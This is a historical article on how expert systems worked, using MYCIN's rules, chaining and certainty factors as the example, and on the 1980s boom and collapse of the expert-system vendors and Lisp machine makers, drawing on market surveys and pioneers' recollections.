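# The collapse of expert systems and why the approach never regained its central role in AI

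## What was an expert system, and how did it reach a conclusion?

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice or makes decisions in a narrow field by reasoning from explicit rules, which people write down after questioning experts. Researchers at Stanford University built the best-known early examples in the 1960s and 1970s, for chemistry and medicine. In the 1980s expert systems became the leading approach in artificial intelligence and the basis of an industry, which began to collapse around 1987. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, the phrase "expert systems" was as common in English-language books as "artificial intelligence" at its peak in the late 1980s. Use of both phrases then fell steeply, and AI went through a two-decade slump known as the "AI winter". The field returned to prominence in the 2010s through deep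 learning, in which networks of simple computing units learn from large amounts of data.

The episode raises the question of whether a stalled approach to AI is delayed or has ended. An approach holds the central role in the field when it leads research and funding and people expect it to produce general machine intelligence. An approach that loses this role was delayed if it later regains it, and has ended if the field moves on without it. Neural networks, the basis of deep learning, were delayed. Elaine Rich's 1983 AI textbook dismissed them in two sentences, but they have the central role today. An approach that has ended in this sense can still be useful. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a transcript of a meeting of expert-systems pioneers, Mark Fox of Carnegie Mellon University remarked that the old techniques continue inside larger systems whose builders no longer advertise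 them.

### From general reasoning to specific knowledge

Early AI researchers hoped to build a general reasoning program that would take some facts and a goal, then search through possible sequences of steps until it found one that reached the goal. But the number of sequences grows so fast that a computer runs out of time and memory long before it reaches a sensible decision. Some researchers, mostly at MIT, made the search manageable by limiting the program to a very simple world, such as a table with a few coloured blocks. Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford kept to real problems and gave the program the knowledge that specialists use to solve them.

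His first system, DENDRAL, came out of a collaboration with the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg. It took a compound's chemical formula and its mass spectrum (a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into) and proposed structures that would account for both. A single formula can correspond to a very large number of structures. An experienced chemist can rule out most of them at a glance, and DENDRAL's rules did the same. Peter Friedland, another of the pioneers at the Computer History Museum meeting, described such rules of thumb as a way to leap through a search space and avoid backtracking.

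This work led to what Feigenbaum called the knowledge principle, which holds that a program's power comes from its knowledge of its subject much more than from the sophistication of its reasoning. He still believes that a few hundred well-chosen rules are enough to match a highly competent professional. He told the 2018 meeting that he had aimed to build the smartest possible performer in each field, and that I. J. Good's paper on an ultra-intelligent machine had been in the back of his mind throughout.

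### The parts of the program

Plenty of ordinary software contains expertise. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives the example of a payroll program, which contains a good deal of tax law. Its programmers have built that law into a fixed sequence of calculations, so the program can only work out salaries, and they would have to recode it to get tax advice. If they stored the same law as separate, explicit statements, the program could use them to answer a user who asked how two more deductions would change the tax.

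The explicit statements make up the knowledge base. The program that applies them to a case is the inference engine, and it contains nothing about tax, medicine or chemistry. Peter Hart, who had worked on a system for mineral exploration, insisted at the Computer History Museum meeting that the knowledge base holds only what a program can interpret. If an engineer consults a blueprint and derives a rule from it, the rule belongs to the knowledge base once it is in a form the inference engine can apply, but the blueprint does not.

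This arrangement was attractive because people could add a rule without rewriting the program around it. Peter Norvig of Google compared conventional programming to following a recipe, where the cook knows each step in advance. With a rule-based system, people can add more rules and the inference engine works out which ones apply.

A knowledge engineer wrote the rules. Feigenbaum coined the term "knowledge engineering", adapting Donald Michie's "epistemological engineering", according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account by the builders of the medical program MYCIN. The engineer interviewed an expert, drafted rules, and ran them against test cases. When the system got a case wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had led to the error and asked the expert what should change. Interviewing experts turned out to be much harder than it sounds here.

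### Forward and backward chaining

MYCIN is the best example of how an expert system worked. The project began at Stanford in 1972, and Edward Shortliffe described the program in his 1974 doctoral dissertation. It advised physicians on blood infections, and later on meningitis, by typing questions to the physician until it had enough information to recommend a treatment. Its rules existed both in Lisp, then the main programming language of AI research, and in stilted but readable English. Rule 050 appears in both forms in a short summary titled *MYCIN*. The third rule below is a lightly reworded version of it. The other three are invented and far simpler than any in the real program.

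1. If the culture came from the patient's blood, then the site of the culture is a sterile site (a part of the body where bacteria do not normally live).
2. If the patient has recently had bowel surgery, then the suspected point of entry is the gastrointestinal tract.
3. If the infection is a primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the bloodstream with no other known source), and the culture comes from a sterile site, and the suspected point of entry is the gastrointestinal tract, then the organism is *Bacteroides*, a gut bacterium.
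4. If the organism is *Bacteroides*, then the treatment should include a drug that works against bacteria living without oxygen.

Forward chaining runs from facts to conclusions. Suppose a physician enters three facts at the start: the infection is a primary bacteraemia, the culture came from blood, and the patient had bowel surgery last week. The engine looks for rules whose conditions all hold. Rules 1 and 2 qualify, so it adds their conclusions to its list of facts. Now all three conditions of rule 3 hold, and the engine adds *Bacteroides*. That conclusion satisfies rule 4, which yields the recommendation. The engine then stops because no rule is left to apply.

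Backward chaining starts instead with a hypothesis and looks for facts that would establish it. Here the hypothesis is that the treatment should include the drug. Rule 4 recommends the drug if the organism is *Bacteroides*, and rule 3 identifies the organism as *Bacteroides* if three conditions hold. No rule can establish the first condition, so the engine asks the physician whether this is a primary bacteraemia. Rule 1 can establish the second, so the engine asks where the culture came from. Rule 2 can establish the third, so it asks about surgery. If the answers satisfy the rules, rule 3 identifies the organism and rule 4 then recommends the drug.

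Both methods reach the same advice from the same four rules, but they require different information from the user. With backward chaining, if the physician answers "no" to the first question, rule 3 fails and the question about surgery never comes up. MYCIN used backward chaining, which suits medicine because every question takes time and some require a laboratory test. Forward chaining suits tasks in which all the data are available at the start. XCON, the most famous commercial expert system, used it to complete customers' orders for computers.

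Whether it reasons forward or backward, the engine keeps a record of the rules it used. A physician could ask MYCIN to justify a recommendation, and the program drew its answer from the rules behind that recommendation. Feigenbaum recalled that a listener told him after a talk that he now understood an expert system to be a program that could explain itself.

### Reasoning with uncertain rules

The list above omits the weight in Rule 050, which gives "suggestive evidence" (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*. DENDRAL needed no weights because its rules were categorical and nested so that contradictory evidence never arose. MYCIN did need them. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, by the MYCIN team, reports that the physicians who supplied the rules kept using phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", and that several rules could bear on the same organism at once.

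The team's answer was the certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed the method in the mid-1970s, and it became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*. When two rules both support a hypothesis, the engine combines their certainty factors like this:

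CF = CF1 + CF2 × (1 − CF1)

If one rule supports a diagnosis at 0.6 and another supports it at 0.5, the first leaves a gap of 0.4 between the current belief and certainty. The second closes half of that gap, adding 0.2 to give 0.8. Applying the rules in the reverse order gives the same result, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8.

When a rule has several conditions joined by "and", the engine multiplies the certainty of the weakest condition by the rule's own weight. Suppose the physician is sure of the primary bacteraemia and of the sterile site, but rule 2 supports the gastrointestinal tract as the point of entry only at 0.8. Rule 050, which has a weight of 0.7, then supports *Bacteroides* at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If a second rule, based on another finding, supports the same organism at 0.5, the two together give 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.78. If a third finding counts against *Bacteroides* at −0.4,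 the engine adds this to 0.78 and divides the sum by one minus the smaller of their absolute values, which gives (0.78 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.63.

That last formula corrected a flaw in MYCIN's original method, which kept one total for the evidence in favour of a conclusion and another for the evidence against, then subtracted the second from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the first total to 0.999, and a single contrary rule at 0.8 would then reduce the result to 0.199. Because MYCIN ignored conditions with a certainty of 0.2 or less, to spare the physician pointless questions, one contrary finding could cancel any amount of support. Bill van Melle redefined how the evidence was combined, and from about 1977 the same rules gave a certainty above 0.99.

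### Why certainty factors are not probabilities

The figure of 0.63 does not mean a 63 per cent chance of *Bacteroides*. A probability has to take account of how common the organism was to begin with and of every rival explanation. The combining formula leaves out the rivals, so *Bacteroides* could score 0.63 and another organism 0.7, even though the probabilities of mutually exclusive explanations cannot add up to more than 1.

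In Shortliffe and Buchanan's original definition, a positive certainty factor measured the share of the remaining doubt about a hypothesis that the evidence removed. If P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) the probability after it, the factor is (P(h|e) − P(h)) ÷ (1 − P(h)). For a rare organism with a starting probability of 0.01, evidence that raises the probability to 0.6 gives a factor of about 0.6, nearly the same as the new probability. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.5, evidence that raises the probability to 0.6 gives a factor of only 0.2, which MYCIN would have ignored. The team defended the method by arguing that most organisms are individually unlikely, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that MYCIN also applied it to yes-or-no questions.

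The numbers also mixed different things. The bacterium *Pseudomonas* had extra weight in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so a figure that looked like a measure of belief also reflected the danger of missing the infection. A weight of 0.2 might mean that the evidence raised the probability by a well-measured 20 per cent, or that whoever wrote the rule was only 20 per cent sure there was any connection. Support also accumulated quickly, since ten rules at 0.2 each bring a hypothesis to 0.89, even if all ten describe much the same symptom.

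*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) proved that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them. It proposed keeping the formulas and redefining the factors to fit. David Heckerman and Shortliffe himself later argued in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks, which use ordinary probability theory to represent how one uncertain fact depends on another, overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

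The MYCIN team had known about several of these faults since at least January 1976, when Shortliffe described them in an internal memo and proposed five alternative models. The team implemented none of the models, mainly because the program's advice already seemed excellent. Time was also short, and some members thought it unreasonable to ask experts for two or more numbers per rule. In addition, MYCIN only had to choose drugs that covered a group of likely organisms. The team accepted that there would have been reason to doubt its choice if it had needed to pick a single best diagnosis.

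### The meningitis evaluation

An earlier trial of MYCIN's advice on blood infections had been encouraging but hard to interpret, because the judges knew which recommendations came from the computer and disagreed among themselves about the right treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded test on meningitis, described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital, with at least one each of viral, tuberculous, fungal and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case, as did five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow in the same specialty, a resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription.

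Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on the management of meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. Each judge rated each prescription as equivalent to his or her own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two grades counted as acceptable, and each prescriber received 80 ratings.

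| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which a treatable pathogen went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 2 in total |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, with two more out of 80 than the best faculty member, who scored 62.5 per cent. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but this is unsurprising because the group included a student, and it does not show that MYCIN was better than the best specialists. MYCIN tied with the treatment the patients had received in the number of cases that a majority of judges found acceptable. The county physicians achieved their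 result partly by giving two or three drugs in six cases where one or none would have been enough.

MYCIN seems to have prescribed about as well as specialists on ten hard cases, which was remarkable for a program with roughly 500 rules. Even the top prescriber failed to satisfy the judges a third of the time. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis, as four of the eight judges would have done, but the other four wanted a second drug and marked it down. The test covered only the prescription. People had already examined the patients and written up the findings, and Yu and colleagues noted that acceptance by physicians, effects on patients, cost and legal liability still had to be studied.

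The result supported Feigenbaum's principle. MYCIN's reasoning was simple and its arithmetic questionable, and Yu and colleagues attributed much of its success to a knowledge base that covered meningitis more comprehensively than most physicians' own knowledge did. But Bobrow and colleagues call MYCIN a "shallow" system because it linked symptoms to diseases in short chains, with no model of how the body works or why a treatment cures. They add that systems of this type often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge. This is one source of what critics came to call brittleness, the tendency to fail badly and without warning just outside the area the rules cover.

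### EMYCIN and the empty shell

MYCIN's inference engine contained no medical knowledge, so it could be separated from the medical rules and reused. The result was EMYCIN, which combined MYCIN's engine with an empty knowledge base that other people could fill with rules about other subjects. The industry came to call such a product a shell. A team with a shell did not have to write an inference engine and could start immediately on interviewing experts and writing rules.

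The inference engine was not as separate from the knowledge as the idea suggests. EMYCIN kept MYCIN's certainty factors along with the rest of its engine, but their faults had been tolerable partly because of the medical problem for which Shortliffe and Buchanan devised them. Mitch Model, who was considering the method for HASP/SIAP, a system outside medicine, was the first to point out how quickly weak evidence added up to near-certainty. The MYCIN team agreed that some fields would need a different formula but never wrote one. The larger limitation, plain from the design, was that a shell came without knowledge, which Feigenbaum himself held to be the source of a system's power.

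## How large did the expert-systems business become, and how did it fall?

The new companies sold shells anyway, along with training courses and the services of knowledge engineers. From about 1983 they had eager customers. Governments in Japan, the United States and Europe had come to see this kind of computing as important to national competitiveness, and large corporations did not want to miss out.

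### What the backers expected

In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. Feigenbaum led a campaign to present it as a major economic threat to the United States. He warned that Japan would overtake America in computing, as it already had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the US government invested heavily in expert systems. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He was not a neutral adviser, since he co-founded three companies in the field. The historian Thomas Haigh, in his Communications of the ACM column, judges the campaign hugely successful. Britain responded to the same fears with its Alvey project, and the European Community with a research programme called ESPRIT.

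In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress direct military applications. Its planners assumed that existing approaches to expert systems, language understanding and computer vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only faster hardware, which the programme would also help develop. They chose a self-driving land vehicle to test whether the parts would work together. The plan made little allowance for the possibility that the methods themselves were inadequate and that faster computers would not fix them.

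American companies also pooled their own money. A 1984 law protected them from antitrust suits for doing research together, and about twenty large firms joined a consortium called MCC. Doug Lenat, its principal scientist, told the Computer History Museum meeting that each member paid $2 million to $3 million a year, which gave MCC $40 million to $50 million a year for AI and several other fields. He insisted that none of this money came from the government until MCC's last few years, contrary to a common belief.

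The enthusiasm soon reached ordinary businesses. Peter Friedland recalled at the Computer History Museum meeting that people began paying very large sums for talks and tutorials on expert systems in late 1983. In 1985 the main international AI conference, until recently an academic event, drew almost 10,000 people to Los Angeles, and about 8,500 of them went to the trade show. Professional advisers took longer to convince. The British consultancy Butler Cox was cautious about expert systems in a 1983 report and confident in a 1987 one, when some vendors were already in trouble.

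### How much money was there?

Estimates of the size of the business differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because they measure different things. Ted Senator writes in *Implications for AI Research* (2026) that estimates of investment are typically around $1 billion for 1985 alone. He knows the field first-hand, having built a well-known system for detecting money laundering at the US Treasury's financial-crime agency. But he gives no source for the figure and does not define "investment", so the figure is at best a rough indication of scale.

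Paul Harmon's annual survey is a better guide to what customers paid. Harmon, who edited a trade newsletter for people who built and managed expert systems, asked vendors about their sales, customers and staff, and compared their answers with what users told him. In Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), he put the total income of American tool vendors at $87.8 million in 1988 and $104.7 million in 1989. A little under a quarter came from consulting and the rest from shells and similar software.

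Harmon called his method "less than scientific" and admitted to massaging the data until they were more or less consistent. He also gives two figures for sales of mid-sized tools in 1989, $23.5 million in his table and $30 million in his text. The higher figure would bring the total for that year to about $113 million. Estimates by the research firm Ovum were roughly twice as high as Harmon's, and he suspected that Ovum had overlooked discounts and site licences. The income of American vendors was therefore probably between $100 million and $200 million a year at the end of the decade.

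This is compatible with Senator's figure of $1 billion. A corporation that hired its own knowledge engineers and bought computers for them was investing in expert systems, but little of that money went to the tool vendors. Harmon also left out hardware and consulting by general firms such as Arthur Andersen. He guessed that this consulting was worth more than $20 million.

The figures do not show the growth that forecasters had expected. T. Grandon Gill, an information systems researcher, later wrote that a market forecast at $4 billion had turned out to be about a tenth of that size. That would be about $400 million, which is well above either estimate of vendors' income but plausible if the forecast included hardware and outside consultants.

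Harmon's survey also complicates the usual date for the collapse. He reported that several vendors went out of business in 1987 and 1988 and that others had to shrink or rewrite their products, but the vendors' combined income was still rising in 1989. The companies in trouble at first were mostly those that sold Lisp-based tools or cheap programs for personal computers. Income from tools for mainframes, the large central computers that ran corporations' main business, doubled from $11 million to $22 million. Harmon also counted several hundred medium-sized or large systems and several thousand smaller ones in working use, and the number was growing even as many of the companies that had promoted them were failing.

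From this he concluded that "the AI winter is over" and that the surviving vendors would have some prosperous years. His earlier forecasts should have made him more careful. He had expected vendors to sell 7,000 mid-sized tools and 400 mainframe tools in 1989, but by his own estimate they sold about 4,500 and 237. In 2018 Harmon told the Computer History Museum meeting that the idea of every company running several expert systems had not worked out. He said that the demand had not appeared after decades and that the business model had been wrong from the beginning.

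### The four main vendors

The best-known companies were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, which Software Memories' *AI memories* calls the "four horsemen" of the business. Their founders and early employees told the companies' stories at the museum meeting about thirty years later, mostly from memory, although Friedland had kept some of the financial papers.

Twenty people founded Teknowledge in 1981, among them Feigenbaum, Friedland and Lenat. The company began by teaching courses, which ranged from a one-day briefing for executives to a six-month programme that at one point had 24 students from all over the world. It then produced a shell called S.1, which was essentially EMYCIN with additions. General Motors and other large corporations bought shares in Teknowledge and commissioned systems from it, and this custom work became its biggest source of income. Denny Brown,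 an early employee, told the Computer History Museum meeting that revenue was about $25 million a year in the mid-1980s.

Teknowledge went public in 1986, but by then its shell faced much cheaper competition. Feigenbaum recalled at the Computer History Museum meeting that the company had spent a million dollars developing its own software when it could have licensed EMYCIN from Stanford. It charged around $20,000 for the shell. Then a Berkeley publisher released a $99 program for personal computers that, in Feigenbaum's words, was "doing the same thing", and a start-up called Neuron Data offered a shell with a graphical display for about $2,500.

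In 1987 Teknowledge dismissed the head of its custom-systems group, and Brown said the group was slow to recover. In 1989 Teknowledge merged with American Cimflex, a private company that wanted a stock-market listing and took majority ownership. Teknowledge became independent again in about 1992 or 1993 and relied mainly on DARPA contracts. Brown dated its bankruptcy to December 2013, whereas Senator said it stopped operating between 2007 and 2010.

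IntelliCorp began as IntelliGenetics, which Feigenbaum, Friedland and two biologists set up to sell software for analysing DNA. They asked investors for $1 million, were told that this was far too little, and received $2 million. The company first sold shares to the public in 1983, raising about $7 million with a prospectus almost entirely about biology. A second sale, through some of Wall Street's leading firms, raised a little over $22 million, and by then the prospectus was almost entirely about expert systems.

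By 1986 investors valued IntelliCorp at around $80 million, roughly nine times its 1985 revenue. Friedland read out the company's figures at the Computer History Museum meeting: revenue was just over $2 million in 1984 and about $9 million in 1985. It peaked at about $20 million a couple of years later. IntelliCorp's main product was a sophisticated shell called KEE, which Harmon still considered the best on the market in 1990. Sales grew slowly until about 1992 and then fell, and IntelliCorp became mainly a service company. Friedland and Feigenbaum remembered it closing in 2001 or 2002, but Senator reports that it sold its assets to the software company Tricentis in 2019.

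Feigenbaum regretted how IntelliCorp had used the money from its share sales. The company could have used it to buy into another line of business, as Symantec did. Gary Hendrix had founded Symantec to let people query a database in English, and the company used the profits from its first product to move into other software, later including security. Feigenbaum said his colleagues had not even considered such a move because they were specialists in expert systems and biology.

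Inference grew out of Chuck Williams's work at the University of Southern California. He and Alex Jacobson, formerly of Hughes Research, started the company around 1979 and kept it going partly by selling a symbolic mathematics program that Stephen Wolfram had developed at Caltech. In 1983 the company raised venture capital, which Williams used to hire staff for a shell called ART. According to Brad Allen, one of the engineers he hired, Inference was taking in a million dollars a month within a month of ART's release. The company later rewrote ART in C, which ran well on ordinary computers, then moved into customer-relations software and went public. It was acquired in 1999, according to Senator.

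Carnegie Group's founders included four Carnegie Mellon University professors, among them John McDermott, who had designed XCON. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the computer maker that used XCON, offered them a contract worth one or two million dollars and another million in equipment in return for shares. They had no business plan at that point and had to write one before DEC would sign. Over the next two years or so, Texas Instruments, Ford, Boeing and a French electrical company made similar deals. Mark Fox, another founder, told the Computer History Museum meeting that Carnegie Group never took venture capital.

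Carnegie Group was running out of money by about 1985, despite a backlog of orders worth millions. Fox blamed the chief executive's spending, fired him and ran the company himself until he had found a new investor and a successor. The company then became profitable and eventually had 300 employees and annual revenue of more than $30 million. It built a program that sorted news stories for Reuters and a logistics planner for the US Army. In 1997 the founders lost confidence in the management, but none of them wanted to take over, so they put the company up for sale. The British firm Logica bought it in 1998 for about $15 million, or half of one year's revenue. Fox attributed the low price to the company's lack of focus.

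All four vendors outlived the boom, though Teknowledge did so only through a merger. The business of selling general-purpose shells failed first. Haigh, who attended the meeting, observed that most of the companies had set out to sell an engine useful in any field but ended up providing services in particular ones. Even the vendors that were doing well in 1989 did not stay independent for long. Aion, the leading seller of mainframe tools, merged with its rival AI Corp in 1992 to form Trinzic, which another software company later bought for $240 million.

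An often repeated but unconfirmed claim is that about 300 AI companies had gone by 1993. Any such count depends on what "gone" means. It might include Teknowledge, which was independent again at about that time, or Advanced Decision Systems, a defence contractor that had not failed when its owners sold it to the consulting firm Booz Allen and Hamilton in 1991.

### Why early sales were misleading

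Brad Allen said at the Computer History Museum meeting that the first vendors had "an extremely skewed image of what the market was". He explained that the federal government was spending heavily on the technology and the vendors had close relations with it, so they assumed that customers in general were just as eager to buy. Inference's million dollars a month came entirely from early adopters who wanted to find out what expert systems could do. After that, they decided either that the product was too expensive or that they would build systems themselves.

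A customer who buys a product to evaluate it pays as much as one who means to use it, but may never buy again. A vendor can grow very quickly by selling to curious customers, but its sales will drop when it runs out of them. Its accounts don't show this risk while sales are growing.

Carnegie Group's early orders fit Allen's description. Fox said that many of its clients had no particular problem to solve and wanted a project that would let them judge whether AI was useful to them. Friedland said that IntelliCorp clients who had first come for help later set up their own groups and stopped needing the company. Buyers of the cheapest tools were often experimenting too. A shell called VP-Expert had sold some 60,000 copies by the end of 1989, far more than any rival, but Cutter Information Corp. reported that most sales of small tools were to schools and individuals who wanted to experiment.

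The early success also made it harder for vendors to change course. They had committed to particular computers, and Allen pointed out that moving a product to different hardware was very expensive at the time. Their revenue had attracted large investments, which they could justify only by growing further.

Allen's account is a recollection by someone who worked for one of the vendors, and it explains the fate of the early companies better than the decline of the whole market. By Harmon's estimate, defence and other government agencies accounted for only 24 per cent of expert-system use at the start of 1990, compared with 34 per cent for manufacturing and 18 per cent for finance. Sellers of PC tools had never depended much on federal contracts, yet their market faded at about the same time. Government spending therefore cannot have been the main reason there, though curiosity may have inflated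 demand for those tools too. Other participants in the meeting blamed poor managers, tools that were too hard to use, or the difficulty of getting knowledge from experts.

### The withdrawal of public money

By the late 1980s DARPA was losing interest in Strategic Computing, the programme it had launched in 1983. Work on speech recognition had gone well, but other parts had disappointed, and budget cuts under President Reagan added to the pressure. At the end of 1987 the agency gave up trying to build an autonomous land vehicle, without having produced the demonstration it had promised Congress. Haigh notes that DARPA-funded research at Carnegie Mellon was nevertheless an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

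DARPA then redirected its computing research towards high-performance computing, which uses very fast machines for large scientific calculations. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote a history of Strategic Computing: "Numerical processing replaced logical processing as the defining goal." Expert systems were the main example of logical processing, so they lost their place in the agency's plans, although DARPA never formally declared the programme a failure.

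It is less clear how quickly the funding fell. DARPA's other contracts did not automatically end when it dropped the vehicle, and the experience of one contractor, Advanced Decision Systems, suggests a slower decline. The company built decision-making software with a great deal of funding from DARPA and the rest of the Defense Department. Brian McCune, one of its founders, told the Computer History Museum meeting that its best years were the late 1980s, when it won contracts of $5 million to $10 million. The owners sold the company in 1991 for about $10 million. McCune thought it would have sold for twice as much in 1989, before AI went out of fashion.

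DARPA kept buying this kind of work in the 1990s. It was Teknowledge's main customer after the company regained its independence, and from about 1996 it paid Lenat's new company, Cycorp, to work on large knowledge bases. These cases suggest that funding shrank gradually after 1987, with some later revivals, rather than stopping at once. But this evidence is indirect, because a few contractors can prosper while an agency's total spending falls. Dating the main cut would require DARPA's annual budgets for expert systems.

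The Fifth Generation project had done much to start the spending in America, and its decline helped to end it. Lenat recalled that by the mid-1990s the project was "sort of crumbling and failing" and that MCC's members had become less afraid of it. They were also turning into multinational companies that worried more about mutual-fund managers than about Japanese competitors. MCC lost its private funding and closed in the late 1990s. Lenat was describing how the project looked to its American rivals, not assessing the research done in Japan. But the American campaign had rested on the claim that the project would soon give Japan the lead in computing, and it had not done so.

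### The warning of 1984

Some researchers had seen the danger while the boom was still growing. In 1984 the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". Drew McDermott of Yale University opened it by describing a "deep unease" among his colleagues that excessive expectations would end in disaster. He then sketched a worst case for five years later, though he thought it unlikely. He said some people called it the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

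Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the disaster was taking place "just as described". Haigh is right about the direction of events, but several details turned out differently.

| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses when its autonomous vehicles fail | DARPA abandoned the land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved on to high-performance computing, though the work on speech had gone well |
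| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and the Japanese government immediately leaves computing | The project faltered, but by Lenat's account American companies lost their fear of it only in the mid-1990s |
| Every start-up fails | Several vendors closed in 1987 and 1988, but the four best-known companies outlasted the decade, one of them through a merger |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments was keeping a low profile by 1989, while IBM and DEC were expanding their products for expert systems |
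| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Funding shrank in the United States, but in South Korea it rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s |
| Researchers hurriedly rename their projects | Research on neural networks went on under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", and Harmon expected "knowledge-based systems" to replace "expert systems" by the end of 1990 |

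McDermott was most accurate about DARPA and least accurate about the speed of the collapse. He imagined government programmes, start-ups and large corporations all giving up within five years. In 1989, the year he had named, American vendors earned more from expert systems than they had the year before. Their decline began with the companies that had tied their software to Lisp and to the expensive machines built to run it, and it continued well into the 1990s.

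## Why did the market for Lisp machines collapse?

IntelliCorp and Inference wrote their shells in Lisp, and the ordinary computers of about 1980 ran large Lisp programs badly. So a few companies built Lisp machines, workstations designed around the language. For a while, Lisp machines were a bigger business than the shells. Symbolics, the largest maker, took in about $114 million in fiscal 1986, more than Harmon estimated for all American vendors of expert-system tools in 1989. Within two years, its income from products had almost halved.

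### What Lisp programs needed from a computer

In most programming languages of the time, the programmer stated in advance whether a variable would hold a whole number, a decimal or a piece of text. The compiler, which translates a program into the processor's own instructions, could then turn an addition into a single instruction. Lisp did not require this. A variable could hold a number and later a list, so the computer had to check what kind of values it had before adding them, and on an ordinary processor every check took extra instructions.

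Lisp programs also constantly create lists and stop using them, and the programmer does not specify when a list is no longer needed. A routine called a garbage collector finds memory that the program can no longer reach and frees it for reuse. On most computers, the program paused noticeably while the collector ran.

Memory was the other problem. *Symbolics, Inc*, a history of the company by Graylin, Kjolaas and other MIT students, explains how it arose on the PDP-10, a DEC computer common in AI laboratories. Each element of a list needs two addresses, one for its content and one for the next element. The PDP-10 packed both into a single 36-bit word, leaving 18 bits for each. That is enough to address only 262,144 locations, or roughly a megabyte of memory, and a large expert system could need several times that. Several people usually had to share the machine as well.

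Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt began building a computer to solve these problems at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974. In their design, each 32-bit word included a 4-bit tag that recorded the type of data in the other 28 bits. A Lisp machine could start adding two values while it checked their tags. If both were whole numbers, the check added no time. Otherwise, the processor discarded the result and switched to a slower routine. The later Symbolics machines had 28-bit addresses, so they could reach a thousand times as many memory locations as the PDP-10.

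The designers also used microcode, a layer of very small steps inside a processor that defines what each of its instructions does. They used it to give the machine single instructions for common Lisp operations and special ones for the garbage collector. In Knight's 1979 thesis, a short factorial function compiled to 16 instructions and 576 bits on the PDP-10, and to 10 instructions and 160 bits on his own machine.

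Programmers liked these machines for more than their speed. A programmer could stop a program halfway, correct it and let it continue, and the machines had windows and a mouse when most terminals showed only text. Russell Noftsker, the head of Symbolics, claimed that they made a Lisp developer ten times as productive, though he had a commercial interest in saying so.

### The four makers

By 1980 MIT had built about thirty Lisp machines and other laboratories were asking for them, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis that draws on more than twenty interviews with people from the industry. Two companies came out of the MIT laboratory that year. Greenblatt helped found one of them, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), and wanted to fund its growth from its own earnings. LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each, but had sold only 23 by the end of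 1983. It then turned to outside investors, who had put in $40 million by late 1985, although its sales in 1984 were just $10 million. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987.

Noftsker had once been the laboratory's administrator. He founded Symbolics with fourteen of its programmers and took venture capital early on. The company's main model, the 3600, arrived about a year late, in 1983, and soon dominated the field. Phillips puts the whole market at $200 million in 1986, with 58 per cent going to Symbolics, 13 per cent to LMI, 12 per cent to Texas Instruments and 9 per cent to Xerox. The estimate looks sound, because 58 per cent of $200 million is $116 million, very close to what Symbolics reported. Graylin and colleagues give its income for three fiscal years:

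| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Part of the drop came from lower prices. Phillips reports that the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

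Texas Instruments bought a quarter of LMI in 1983, lost patience with LMI's manufacturing problems, and licensed LMI's design to make a machine called the Explorer. It won an order for 400 machines from another MIT laboratory at prices that LMI and Symbolics could not match. It also won a three-year, $42 million contract with the computer maker Sperry. It gave up the Explorer in 1991. Xerox sold the cheapest machines, at $9,995 and $15,865 in 1985. It moved its AI business into a separate company in 1988 and closed that company a year later.

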